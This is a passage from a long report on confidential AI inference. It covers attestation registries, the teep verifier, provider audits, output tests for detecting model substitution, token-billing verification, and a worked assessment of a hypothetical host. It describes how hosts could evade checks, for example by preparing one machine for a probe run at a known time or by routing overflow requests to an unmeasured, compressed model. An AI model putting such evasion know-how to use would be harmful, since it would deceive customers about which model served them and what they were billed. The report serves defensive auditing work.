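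The results from May 2026 had 22 entries for four services, and only 11 contained any evidence. NEAR AI didn't recognise two of the model names. Two requests to Venice timed out after 60 seconds, and a third returned a message that no attestation existed for that model. All six Tinfoil entries were empty, two of them because of connection errors. The summary column marks all 11 entries without evidence as a "gap", the same label it uses for evidence that fails. Tinfoil and Phala therefore look equally bad in that column, although Miller's written verdicts put Tinfoil a stage higher.

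The columns change every day, but the verdicts rely on people reading configurations and stay the same until somebody revises them. An up-to-date column can therefore appear beside a verdict on software that the provider has since replaced.

No column compares the name of the model that answered with the name of the model requested, so the daily probe would have missed the swap of DeepSeek for Qwen that hermes-agent caught. No column covers the weights either. Because the probe comes from one known source, a host could in principle keep one well-configured machine ready for it.

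### Teep's 42 factors

*Teep* (2026), a free program, runs a longer list of checks on the customer's own computer. It sits between the customer's software and the AI service, verifies the service and encrypts the prompt. The version of 25 April 2026 has 29 tests, which its developers call factors. Ten check whether the hardware is genuine and started approved software. Eleven cover the encryption key and the GPU. The other eight cover where the software came from and how the parts fit together, including whether the CPU's evidence is tied to the GPU's. For services with an attested gateway, 13 more factors test the gateway, mostly by repeating the hardware checks on it.

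Factor 24, "measured_model_weights", matters most for model identity. A service passes it only if the attestation proves the hash of specific weights. The registry lacks this test, and a service that passed it would have closed the gap that Bednar found at Venice.

It is much harder to say which providers pass, because teep's published list describes the factor without giving results for each provider. Bednar's evidence from August suggests that Venice's route through Phala should fail, because the weights were outside the measured claims. Tinfoil looks like the best candidate, since its measurement depends on the root hash of the weights, but the April version of teep doesn't support it. That version supports Venice, NEAR AI (directly or through its gateway), NanoGPT, Chutes and Phala Cloud, none of which has a published pass. Customers with an account can check by running "teep verify",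 which prints the result of every factor.

Teep blocks a request over a failed factor only if that factor is enforced, and users can choose which factors to enforce. Its documentation describes failing factors as known limitations of the services, which suggests that some fail routinely while prompts still go through. Anyone who cares about the weights therefore has reason to make sure factor 24 is enforced, though this may make some services unusable.

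Teep caches a successful attestation result for ten minutes. The first request takes an extra 200 to 500 milliseconds, and later ones take less than 1 millisecond extra. Reusing a result is less risky where teep encrypts to a key created inside the TEE, because a machine that restarts with other software loses the key and can't read prompts encrypted to it. It is riskier if Intel revokes a chip's certificate or a reviewer publishes a serious flaw, since teep may keep accepting the machine until the cached result expires. It may also be riskier with NanoGPT, for which teep lists attestation but neither end-to-end encryption nor a connection fixed to one machine.

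Even checking all 42 factors would not have caught the missing password that teemoon recorded in August or the unprotected reply key that KTibow reported in November. A configuration without a password still has a valid hash. One factor tests encryption with a complete round trip, but that test passes even if someone in between could have changed the reply key.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

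The thorough checks are the slow ones:

| Check | What it examined | How old the result could be |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues' review of Google | Access lists that Google extracted on 20 June 2025, among other things | Nearly five months when NCC Group published it on 11 November |
| zkSecurity's audit | dstack code from May 2025, with repairs in version 0.5.3 | Almost 11 months when the registry found Phala running versions 0.5.5 and 0.5.8 |
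| teemoon's reviews | Each new NEAR AI image | Until the next image |
| The registry's probe | Evidence at 13:17 UTC | One day |
| *Teep* | Evidence from the machine in use | Ten minutes |

An audit's warning remains useful until someone acts on it. zkSecurity's warning about changeable labels was still accurate a year later because Phala's key service still used them. Favourable results go out of date sooner, because a statement that a version has no known backdoor is of little use once the provider has installed another version.

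Frequent checks can miss short-lived faults too. Suppose that a fault lasts one hour and would be visible in the evidence. A probe that runs once a day at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance of catching it, about 4%. If the fault returns for an hour every day, the chance of catching it at least once in 30 days rises to

1 − (23/24)³⁰ ≈ 72%

The registry, however, runs at a fixed, publicly known time, 13:17 UTC, so it won't catch a host that misbehaves only at other times. Running it at random times would keep hosts from knowing when they will be checked, and would take almost no extra work.

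Early human review has produced the best results. Trail of Bits found WhatsApp's flaws while Meta could still fix them before launch, and teemoon's reviewers saw the missing password about three months before the attack. No tool found these problems. But no reviewer was watching when Qwen answered in place of DeepSeek one day in May, and a simple rule caught it immediately.

Tools can alert reviewers to a new measurement, which means that something has changed, and reviewers' findings can be turned into new automated checks. At present, the tools are weaker at incorporating those findings. A rule that rejects any SGLang configuration without an administrator's password would take a few lines of code, and from August onwards it would have flagged the NEAR AI images that worried teemoon. Neither the registry's columns nor teep's list of factors includes such a check.

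## Why few providers publish audit tools or independent evaluations

Anyone could write such a rule for NEAR AI because the company publishes its configurations. Most outside checking depends on similar decisions that only the provider can make. The table lists what ten providers had published by early December 2026, with the year or month of the latest evidence. "Unknown" means that no known source settles the point, though the provider may have acted without announcing it. The row for Chutes, which hosts open-weight models, draws on the company's *Private inference*, which explains to developers how to fetch its attestation evidence.

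| Provider | Open serving code | Reproducible build | Public verifier | Weights bound to attestation | Published outside audit | Bug bounty for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (June 2026) | Some components | No | Yes, research tools | Yes, by its own account | EY, on server preparation | Yes |
| Google (June 2026) | Connection library only | No | Ledger of hashes only | Unknown | NCC Group | Promised in 2025 |
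| Meta, for WhatsApp (2026) | Unknown | In progress | Unknown | Unknown | Trail of Bits and NCC Group | Unknown |
| Tinfoil (2026) | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Yes | Unknown | None known to Miller |
| NEAR AI (Nov 2026) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | zkSecurity, on dstack only | None known to Miller |
| Phala (Nov 2026) | dstack, yes | Unknown | Yes, with gaps in May | Unknown | zkSecurity, on dstack only | None known to Miller |
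| Venice (Nov 2026) | Unknown for its own servers | No, gateway code assembled at startup | Other people's clients | No | zkSecurity, on dstack only | None known to Miller |
| Chutes (Nov 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Script, needs a login | Unknown | Unknown | None known to Miller |
| Cohere (Sept 2026) | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| sol pbc (Nov 2026) | Build recipe and client | Partly, and no outsider has tried it | Yes, in the client | Unknown | None yet | Unknown |

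What providers publish depends roughly on their size. The three largest companies have all published outside assessments of their services, but Google shows outsiders almost none of its serving code and Apple shows only parts. Several smaller hosts publish code and verification tools but have no known audit of the whole service. Providers publish the least about model weights, and only Tinfoil has described its method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it.

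Miller made two stronger statements about the smaller hosts in November 2026. One was that nobody except zkSecurity had professionally audited the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice share. Nothing public contradicts this. The other firms' reviews concern other companies' systems. Phala's audit page describes zkSecurity's audit, and Phala would gain from advertising a second one. But the claim depends heavily on the word "professional", because Kang's academic group audited six attested inference systems and teemoon has been reviewing NEAR AI's images since July.

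Miller also said that no private inference provider he knows of has a bug bounty covering its inference service. Taken literally, this is wrong, since Apple's bounty covers Private Cloud Compute. He seems to have meant smaller hosts, and for them it may well be right. He links to NEAR's page on HackenProof, a site where companies post bounties, presumably because NEAR's programme there leaves out its AI service. But a single bounty page he overlooked would refute the claim.

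### Reasons the providers give

Providers rarely explain why they haven't published audit tools or independent evaluations, but several argue that customers don't need a third party's opinion. Cohere tells customers that attestation turns "trust us" into "verify it yourself", and that they can rely on the hardware, an independent verifier and source code open to inspection. Tinfoil objects to dependence on auditors for similar reasons. Neither has said that it turned down an audit on these grounds, so any link between this view and the lack of published evaluations is an inference.

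The argument also rests on the assumption that if anyone can inspect code, someone has. NEAR AI's code was public when the intruder got in. Afterwards, NEAR AI wrote that it was now treating the inference software and surrounding services "with the same rigor as the enclave itself" (an enclave is a TEE). This implies that it had been less rigorous about them before, and is the best evidence that trust in the hardware can distract a provider from everything else. The company patched its servers, completed a forensic review and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers, but did not announce an outside audit or a bounty in its incident report.

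sol pbc has the plainest reason for waiting, which is that it wants to close the gaps it already knows about first. For a small company this makes some sense, because auditors would otherwise charge for rediscovering them. The trouble is that six of the items on its list have no date, so the audit has none either. Meta didn't wait until its service was finished before bringing in Trail of Bits.

### Reasons with some evidence behind them

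Frequent releases make a full audit of every version impractical. zkSecurity's two consultants had 15 weekdays to audit dstack, or at most 30 person-days. At 30 person-days each, auditing just two dozen of NEAR AI's images would take 720 person-days, over seven times the effort that went into the review of Google.

Auditors don't have to match the pace of rapid releases, however. They can review only the changes, or engineers can shrink the part of the system that must be trusted. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a design that keeps most of the serving software outside that part, so engineers can change it often without endangering the data. Only a small program called the loader handles decrypted data and passes it to the AI chip. A new audit would be needed only when the loader or its safeguards changed. Rapid releases therefore help explain why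 audits go out of date, but they are a weaker explanation for why a host has never had one.

The lack of a common evidence format is a better explanation for the shortage of public tools. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes the problem. Some providers attest each model, while others attest a router. Some supply a key for encrypting the prompt, while others tie their evidence to the key of the web connection. One update can break verification for a subset of models, and customers' security teams have to inspect each provider's evidence by hand. Phala sells a remedy, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem, but independent tools have had the same difficulty. In the spring, neither Miller's registry nor teep could check Tinfoil.

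Whoever maintains a public checker has to learn each provider's procedures separately, and Chutes shows how much work a single provider can add. Anyone can list its models, but fetching the evidence requires a customer's key, the identifier of one deployment and a nonce of exactly 64 hexadecimal characters. Ten of the 18 models in its November catalogue had names ending in "-TEE", yet Chutes tells developers to ignore the suffix and read a separate field. It also tells them that until they have run Intel's validation procedure, they may claim only that their software could parse the evidence, not that the evidence is verified.

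Phala's remedy is a gateway that checks each provider's evidence, whatever its form, and gives the customer one kind of signed receipt. Phala's *Private Inference* lists routes to Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Chutes and three other companies. A receipt can include the route chosen and the result of checking the provider. It can also include hashes of the request, as the customer sent it and as the provider received it, and of the answer on its way back. After a swap like the one from DeepSeek to Qwen, the receipt would help an investigator see where the request went.

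But the customer then depends on the gateway to check properly. Phala says its gateway can block requests that lack required proof, though the gateway it runs for Venice wasn't doing so in August.

There is also no agreed standard for what an evaluation should cover. RFC 9334 gives engineers a shared vocabulary, and Cohere's two verification methods both follow it, but it doesn't define what a service must do to pass. Agar, in *Private AI inference*, a post for Chutes, complains that even the term "private AI inference" can mean a dedicated endpoint or a deployment in the customer's own cloud. Google has begun contributing to a standard, though Anderson and colleagues' report describes its IETF proposal as early-stage. A provider that pays for an audit today negotiates the scope itself, so customers can't easily compare the report with anyone else's. This plausibly makes audits less worth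 buying, but no provider has said so.

### Reasons that remain guesses

Companies with closed models have secrets to protect. Anthropic names the security of Claude's weights as one of its two main reasons for working on confidential inference. None of the ten providers is known to have given secrecy as its reason for not publishing an audit, and a provider can publish some evidence without revealing its secrets, such as a hash of private weights. NCC Group read Google's source code, wrote private reports for Google and then published a summary. Cohere, which sells its own models, says its serving code is open.

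Secrecy is more convincing as a reason for keeping code closed. Google runs its models on chips it designed and filters the answers for policy violations and copyrighted text. Publishing the filters might help people get around them, though Google hasn't given that as a reason.

Then there is the cost, which outsiders can estimate only crudely. By Miller's figures, hosts using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's 25 trillion tokens a day, or 125 billion. Chutes charges from about 4 cents to $1.85 per million input tokens for its "-TEE" models. At 4 cents, 125 billion tokens would bring in $5,000 a day, and at $1 they would bring in $125,000. Suppose a consultant costs $2,000 a day, which is an assumption, as neither Google nor NCC Group has published a price. The two audits would then compare with the combined sales of all these hosts through OpenRouter as follows:

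| Audit | Person-days | Assumed cost | Days of sales at $1 per million tokens | Days of sales at 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC Group's review of Google | 100 | $200,000 | 1.6 | 40 |
| zkSecurity's audit of dstack | up to 30 | $60,000 | 0.5 | 12 |

These figures are revenue before GPU costs, and the hosts have to share it. They also exclude customers who buy directly. On these numbers, a review on Google's scale could be a serious expense for one small host, while an occasional audit like zkSecurity's looks affordable. Hosts that use dstack could also split the bill, although each would be better off if another paid. Such an expense is harder to plan for when income can disappear suddenly. According to Phala's own page, its OpenRouter traffic was 648,000 tokens on 11 November, the last day before it stopped, down from tens of billions.

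The 0.5% share is a poor measure of demand for audits, because people also choose a host for its price, speed and range of models, and the companies with the most sensitive data may never buy through OpenRouter. Large buyers seem to want more than promises about confidentiality. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change to its data retention policy. OpenRouter's decision to drop three hosts in November suggests the same. There is no comparable sign that large customers demand proof of which model answered, which may be one reason the weights column has so many gaps.

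Fear of publishing flaws is the hardest explanation to test, because outsiders can't see whether a company has kept an audit private. Some of the ten may have unflattering reports that they never published. Phala's loss of traffic shows how much bad news can hurt a provider, though it followed a breach rather than an audit. But Trail of Bits published all its findings on WhatsApp, even those that Meta had chosen not to fix. A company that fixes the worst flaws first can evidently withstand disclosure, at least if it is as large as Meta.

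### How much of the promised openness has arrived

Cohere claims more openness than the other providers. In September 2026 it still planned to open the full serving stack of Model Vault, its product for running models on machines reserved for one customer. According to Kerner, the purpose was to let independent auditors confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. Cohere's documentation now describes the code as already open and reproducibly built. On AMD machines, the customer's proxy accepts new expected measurements only after verifying a signature tied to a public log.

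If that account is right, Cohere has done its part of the plan, but no outside auditor is known to have done a rebuild or review. An audit limited to the stated purpose wouldn't confirm which model is being served, because Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, serving workload and container policy among the things it measures but doesn't mention the weights.

Google set out its November 2025 plan in a statement within Anderson and colleagues' report. It promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers to confirm that only programs it had endorsed were involved. It also promised more audits, more code and program files to inspect, and a bug bounty that covers the service. Seven months later, *OpenPcc* still described the service as closed-source, with no program file available for inspection. Whether Google has since extended the bounty or opened the evidence to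 experts is unknown. The completed steps, the first audit and the ledger of hashes, were already in place when Google announced the plan.

Google has been more open about its work for Apple on the Private Cloud Compute platform, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced in June. Google Cloud describes the host stack, the software beneath the protected machines, as open source and jointly engineered. Apple said that details of the platform's research programme would follow later in 2026. Apple's requirements are presumably part of the reason for this openness. If so, a large enough customer can get transparency that Google's own users haven't been given.

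sol pbc's list of gaps is unusually specific. The model server keeps a cache of recent prompts for each user's journal, and nothing clears it until newer entries push the old ones out or the machine restarts. A second cache, for pictures, doesn't separate one user's journal from another's at all. The company plans to fix both in its next image, when the client will also stop accepting two processor families that the service doesn't use. The undated items include a public log outside the company's control and evidence that a given machine belongs to it.

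In sol pbc's own comparison with other services, jer and extro credit the company with seven of 13 safeguards and mark an eighth as partial. As of 18 November, none of the listed repairs had been made. The list covers only problems the company has noticed itself, but an auditor could start from it and spend the paid hours looking for others.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two large laboratories have published less that outsiders could test. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced private inference at its developer conference on 29 September and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. The feature processes prompts in attested hardware that OpenAI's engineers are not supposed to be able to see into. The product page lists it as an alpha (early test) version, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. The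 Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026) adds that OpenAI hasn't announced a price.

A companion system scans for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. The published descriptions concern confidentiality. OpenAI's weights are also private, so customers could use a fingerprint to check that the model hadn't changed, but outsiders couldn't match it to published files.

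Anthropic's nearest product is a scheme called EFS. According to 凤凰网, the company announced it in September 2026 and planned to make it fully available later that autumn. EFS stores data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own keys. Automated monitoring sends warnings straight to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to look at them. The scheme changes who holds the stored data but, as described, offers no evidence about the software or the model.

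As far as the public record shows, attested inference at Anthropic is still research. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their report in June 2025, and Anthropic wrote that it was too soon to predict what features might follow. Anthropic was working on an implementation, but *OpenPcc* noted a year later that the report had not come with one that others could deploy.

The design would also leave the choice of model to Anthropic. Its loader isn't tied to a particular model, and it accepts any program that the company's build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed the code. A separate keyserver controls which machines can decrypt data. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other parties validate the trusted code and run their own keyservers. An outside party running a keyserver could withhold the keys from a release it had not approved, which is more power than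 any auditor of the ten services is known to have.

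## What an independent assessment would need to check

An outsider with that much access would still have to decide what to check, because no adopted standard specifies it. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including the EU AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. None requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on their bill is right. The specification here synthesizes the audits, attacks and research designs, and no standards body has adopted it.

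### The claim, the adversary and the assessor

An assessor needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "We serve genuine Qwen3.8-27B" is too vague because it doesn't specify the files, precision or dates. A testable version would be that, throughout a given month, one endpoint answered every request using the 16-bit weights in one commit of the developer's repository, under the published settings. If a provider has never stated its claim, *Auditing a project* treats that as the first finding.

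Zhou and colleagues put the customer's side of the bargain into two conditions, which must hold for every request *x*:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε  and  *c*(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*))

*S*(*x*) is the probability distribution of the service's answers, and *M*\*(*x*) is the distribution the promised model would give. *D* measures the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless differences in hardware and software. In the billing condition, *c* is the amount charged, τ is the number of tokens the service actually used, and π is the published price rule. The assessor should fix *D* and ε before collecting any answers, so that the results can't influence either choice.

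The assessor also has to decide which attackers the evidence should withstand. At a minimum, it should withstand the host, which controls all software outside the TEE, saves money by cheating and may recognise test accounts. Deciding whether to include physical attacks is harder. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for attesting what happens to large models, excludes attackers who tap the memory or swap a GPU. That is reasonable for servers rented from a large cloud operator. If the host owns its rack, the assessor should either inspect the site or state that forged attestations are out of scope.

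The assessor's independence depends on the contract, and the earlier cases suggest some terms. The provider should pay the same fee whatever the result. It should give the assessor the source code, build records, routing records and a test deployment that the assessor may break. The provider should not know which accounts send the hidden tests. The assessor should be free to publish every finding, including flaws that the provider decides not to fix, as Trail of Bits did for WhatsApp. The provider can fairly ask for a short delay in publication to fix an exploitable flaw, but not for a more favorable conclusion. A report that only selected readers may rely on, like EY's on Apple, wouldn't meet the public's need.

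### Checks along the model-identity chain

The table covers each link in the chain from the advertised name to the answer, plus the service's history. If the provider refuses access to a link, the assessor should record that link as "not assessed" rather than as a pass.

| Link | Question | Evidence to collect | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advertised name | Which files does the name stand for? | A signed statement of repository, commit and precision, and a list of aliases | Request the model by its current name, every alias and every retired name | A name leads to other files without notice |
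| 2 and 3. Weight files and fingerprint | Does the fingerprint belong to the published model? | The published weights and the exact packing or hashing tool | Download the commit and recompute the fingerprint | The two values differ |
| 4. Measured software | Does the published source produce the running program? | Source, build instructions and reported measurements | Rebuild it on the assessor's own computer | The measurements differ, or no outsider can rebuild it |
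| 4. Unmeasured inputs | What could change the answer and leave the measurement alone? | A list of everything the machine reads after launch | Change each input on a test machine and fetch a new attestation | The model or its settings change and the attestation does not |
| 5. Hardware signature | Does the attested GPU do the work for the attested CPU? | Both chips' reports and the record of the encrypted session between them | Attach an unprotected GPU, then forward a report from a GPU elsewhere | The service still presents valid evidence |
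| 6. Connection key | Does the client fail closed? | The client's code and a capture of its network traffic | Offer an old nonce, a foreign key, outdated firmware and a missing report | Any part of the prompt leaves the client |
| 7. Gateways | Where can each request go? | Route lists, fallback rules and an attestation for every hop | Overload the model's machines, then take them offline | Another model answers without notice |
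| 8. Answer | Do the answers fit the reference model? | Answers collected through ordinary accounts | Hidden output tests | The difference exceeds the limit fixed in advance |
| History | Did only announced versions run? | The transparency log, and attestations fetched at random times | Compare them | A machine reports a measurement that the log lacks |

Most of the work is identifying the unmeasured inputs, because the assessor has no complete list of them. On Intel machines, the assessor can start with *Teep*, which replays the machine's log of startup events and compares the result with the values the hardware signed to check whether the log is complete. The assessor can then trace what the software reads, such as settings, disks, network addresses and remote commands, and test anything that neither the log nor a measured file covers.

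Even when the fingerprint of the weights matches, an assessor would need to check whether the weights could have changed since it was computed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that saves time by hashing the weights once at startup and reusing the fingerprint for every later answer. This is safe only if nothing can change the weights in memory, so the assessor has to look for features like SGLang's weight-update route. The design's fingerprint also covers an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing the base files. A fingerprint of the base files alone would miss it.

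Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on session keys to link the CPU and GPU. The two chips agree on these keys when the protected machine starts, and the CPU's attestation covers the exchange, which ties later traffic to the attested GPU. The researchers checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, but assumed that the key exchange works and did not model someone reassigning the GPU. An assessor with a test machine should therefore try reassigning it.

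An assessment of a gateway would need to check when it verifies and where it can send requests. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), existing attested gateways verify only after the client has sent the request body, which is too late for a refusal to protect the prompt. The paper's own gateway fixes the provider and endpoint in its attested image, so the operator can't redirect a request. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) argues that a useful gateway can't fix every routing choice in one image. Its gateway accepts only routes that both the operator's policy and the customer's contract allow, and it produces evidence of the route, any fallback and the charge. The fixed route is easier to assess because the assessor can check most of it by rebuilding the image. With flexible routing, the assessor has to read the policy and test each permitted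 fallback, but customers still get answers when a machine fails.

Neither kind of evidence has a common format yet. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signed records across several hops, still lacks a public verifier library, independent implementations and an agreed way to find signing keys. For now, an assessor will probably have to write some verification code for each provider.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. It asks the endpoint for random digits or strings, which different models produce with different biases. With commercial models, it typically needed about 64 queries to detect a substitute answering 5% of requests, and about eight to detect one answering 40%. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, a stricter version with 80 queries detected it 85% of the time, and it raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases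 with no substitution. But the 85% rate applies to only 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related, as they would be if a host substituted a model to save money.

Researchers compared providers that host the same open-weight model and found that 14 of 15 pairs differed measurably. A failed output test is therefore a reason to recheck the earlier links, and it can support an accusation only when combined with evidence from that recheck.

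### What the weight fingerprint leaves open

A host can load the right files and still deliver something the customer didn't expect, so the claim should cover the settings below, or the report should say that it doesn't.

**Compression.** The fingerprint covers the files on disk, but a model server can round the weights as it loads them. The assessor should check that the measured configuration includes the precision settings and that nobody can override them. If the host stores a compressed copy, it must be linked to the published original. The assessor can repeat the compression, or the host can run it in a TEE that attests to the fingerprints before and after. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1 8B, and it took 813 seconds, compared with 774 without the measurements.

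An assessor should check whether the service provides the context length it advertises. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a scripted conversation of 25 turns. The user gives the model an identity and states a preference, changes the preference after some unrelated talk, and at the end asks the model to recall both the identity and the preference. A service that silently drops older text will get this wrong. They found weakened memory on some gateways, along with silent substitutions and departures from announced prices. A single lapse could also be the model's own mistake, so the assessor should run the same conversation on a reference copy. The assessor should also add a test close to the advertised limit.

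An assessment would need to check sampling settings, system prompts and filters, because they can all change an answer and output tests can't distinguish their effects from a change of weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend brand A and brand B, but the service recommends A 80% of the time. A rule that multiplies A's probability by 1.6 and B's by 0.4 would produce this result from the original weights, but so could a different model with no such rule.

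Camargo's remedy is for the service to attest to its inference policy, meaning the rules that steer or filter text while the model runs. The signed evidence would be

*R* = Sign(H(weights), H(policy), H(sampler), H(code), time)

where H is a hash. A longer version adds hashes of the hidden system prompt and of the sources from which the service retrieves text. The provider would log every change of policy, and authorised reviewers would read the policies themselves, because a hash can show that a rule is unchanged but not that it is fair. The proposal is conceptual, and Camargo doesn't claim that any major provider secretly steers its answers. Still, it gives the assessor a list of files to ask for.

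*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* goes further by having the hardware sign the fingerprint of the weights, the system prompt, the inputs and the output together for each answer. This works best with one fixed system prompt. A service that inserts the date or the user's location into the prompt would have to measure the template and record what it inserted.

**Token billing.** Lin and colleagues calculate what a call should cost as

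(input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

where cached tokens are input that the service has processed before and may bill at a discount. Take a call with 10,000 input tokens, 6,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. At $1, $0.10 and $3 per million tokens respectively, it should cost $0.0076. A host that forgot the discount would charge $0.013, or 71% more.

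An assessor can recount the visible tokens with the model's published tokenizer, but not the hidden reasoning tokens. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that three recent auditing schemes let providers overstate usage undetected, because auditors could inspect only evidence the provider supplied.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system, TokenProv, for cases where a broker forwards calls to a provider. The user signs an authorisation with a spending limit. The provider registers hashes of the model, the tokenizer and its serving rules, including those for metering and pricing. When the provider accepts a call, it and the broker both sign a record, and the provider later issues a receipt with the token counts and the charge.

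The auditor requires exactly one receipt for each accepted call and then recomputes the bill. This catches a broker that duplicates one genuine receipt and omits another, which someone checking each receipt separately would miss. To prove the token counts, the provider either meters the tokens in a TEE or commits to the underlying data and proves the counts later if an auditor asks.

With signed receipts alone, TokenProv kept between 94% and 107% of normal throughput across five models. In a separate test of eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. The guarantee covers only calls for which the auditor receives a signed record, and every company on the route has to take part. Where no such system exists, the assessor should report hidden tokens as unverified.

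### When the weights are closed

With a closed model, outsiders have no published files to compare the fingerprint with, so they cannot confirm that it belongs to the named model. A provider could load its cheaper model on the first day, publish that model's fingerprint under the name of the more expensive one, and never change anything. Every client would see a constant, correctly signed fingerprint for the wrong model.

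Someone the customer trusts has to link the fingerprint to the model. If one company develops the model and another hosts it, the developer can sign the fingerprint, and would risk its reputation by signing a false one. If the developer is also the host, an assessor with private access could compute the fingerprint from the developer's release archive, compare the archive with the records of the model's training and testing, and sign the result. Customers would then depend on the assessor's honesty and on the archive being genuine.

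Research designs tend to assume this link. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, a trusted authority supplies the expected values. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a way to audit closed models, assumes that the provider publishes a hash of the base model. Customers can then check, without seeing any weights, that later fine-tuning followed the contract and that answers came from the verified model. A false hash would undermine both checks.

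Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, offer a different way to give a closed model's fingerprint some meaning, which is to tie it to test results. (The similarly named proposal for secret source code is separate.) Their protocol has three stages:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, a TEE compresses it and attests to the fingerprints of the original and the compressed copy.
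2. The developer and the auditor each check a fresh TEE and send it encrypted files, the developer the weights and the auditor the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of all these files to the score. The statement goes into a transparency log.
3. The TEE that serves customers loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the logged statement. Each customer can get an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

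The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them.

The prototype ran a version of Llama-3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclaves had no GPU, which made the test slow and expensive:

| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
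|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary CPU. A test with a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the GPU.

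Protected GPUs have since removed most of this obstacle. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran a general-knowledge benchmark on three models with an Intel TEE and an NVIDIA H100. Measuring and attesting added 0.9% to 2.5% to the running time when the questions were in memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when the machine read them from disk. The baseline was the same TEE without the measurements, so these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

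A score narrows down what a closed model could be but doesn't identify it, because different models can score alike. The altered copy at Prime Intellect did as well as the original on tests of ability. The evidence is weaker still if the auditor tested only a compressed copy and customers get the full model. The TEE's attestation proves where the copy came from, but someone still has to show that it behaves like the full model.

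### A worked assessment

Suppose a company called Larkfield hosts Qwen3.8-27B on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs that it rents from a large cloud operator. A gateway in a TEE passes requests to eight machines that run the model. Larkfield claims that, for 30 days, it answered every request for the model using the developer's 16-bit weights from one named commit. The cloud operator vouches for the location of the machines, so the assessor declares physical attacks out of scope.

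The early checks pass. The assessor rebuilds the software for the gateway and the model machines and gets the reported measurements. The weights come to about 54 GB, and packing them again gives the same root hash. Swapping the GPU on the test deployment makes the attestation fail. The client rejects 12 kinds of bad evidence, and the network capture shows that no prompt left the computer.

Over the month, the assessor also fetches 720 attestations at random times, an average of one an hour, and finds every measurement in the log. If an unlogged version had run on all eight machines for three hours in total, these checks would have had about a 95% chance of detecting it.

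For the hidden output test, the assessor calibrates an automatic check on copies of the models that it runs itself. The check objects to 1% of genuine answers and to 60% of answers from a smaller Qwen model. The assessor decides in advance to send 400 requests, at random times and from several ordinary accounts, and to raise a flag at ten or more objections. An honest host should produce about four objections and will reach ten less than 1% of the time. If Larkfield used the smaller model for 5% of requests, the expected number would be

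400 × (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%) = 15.8

and the total would reach ten about 95% of the time. The assessor counts five.

That is good evidence against the smaller model handling 5% or more of requests, but almost no evidence about an 8-bit copy of the right model. If the check flags 2% of that copy's answers, a host that used it for every request would still reach ten flagged answers only about 28% of the time. For this kind of swap, the assessor has to rely on the attestation, and therefore on every request having reached an attested machine.

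The claim fails at the gateway, which reads the address of an overflow machine from a database that Larkfield's staff can edit and the measurement does not cover. When the assessor overloads the test deployment, the gateway sends the extra requests to an 8-bit copy of the model. The replies still carry the requested model's name, and the gateway's attestation looks the same. Larkfield says it added the address for a trial and never used it with customers. Its routing records are consistent with this, but they go back only seven days and Larkfield keeps them itself.

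The verdict could read as follows:

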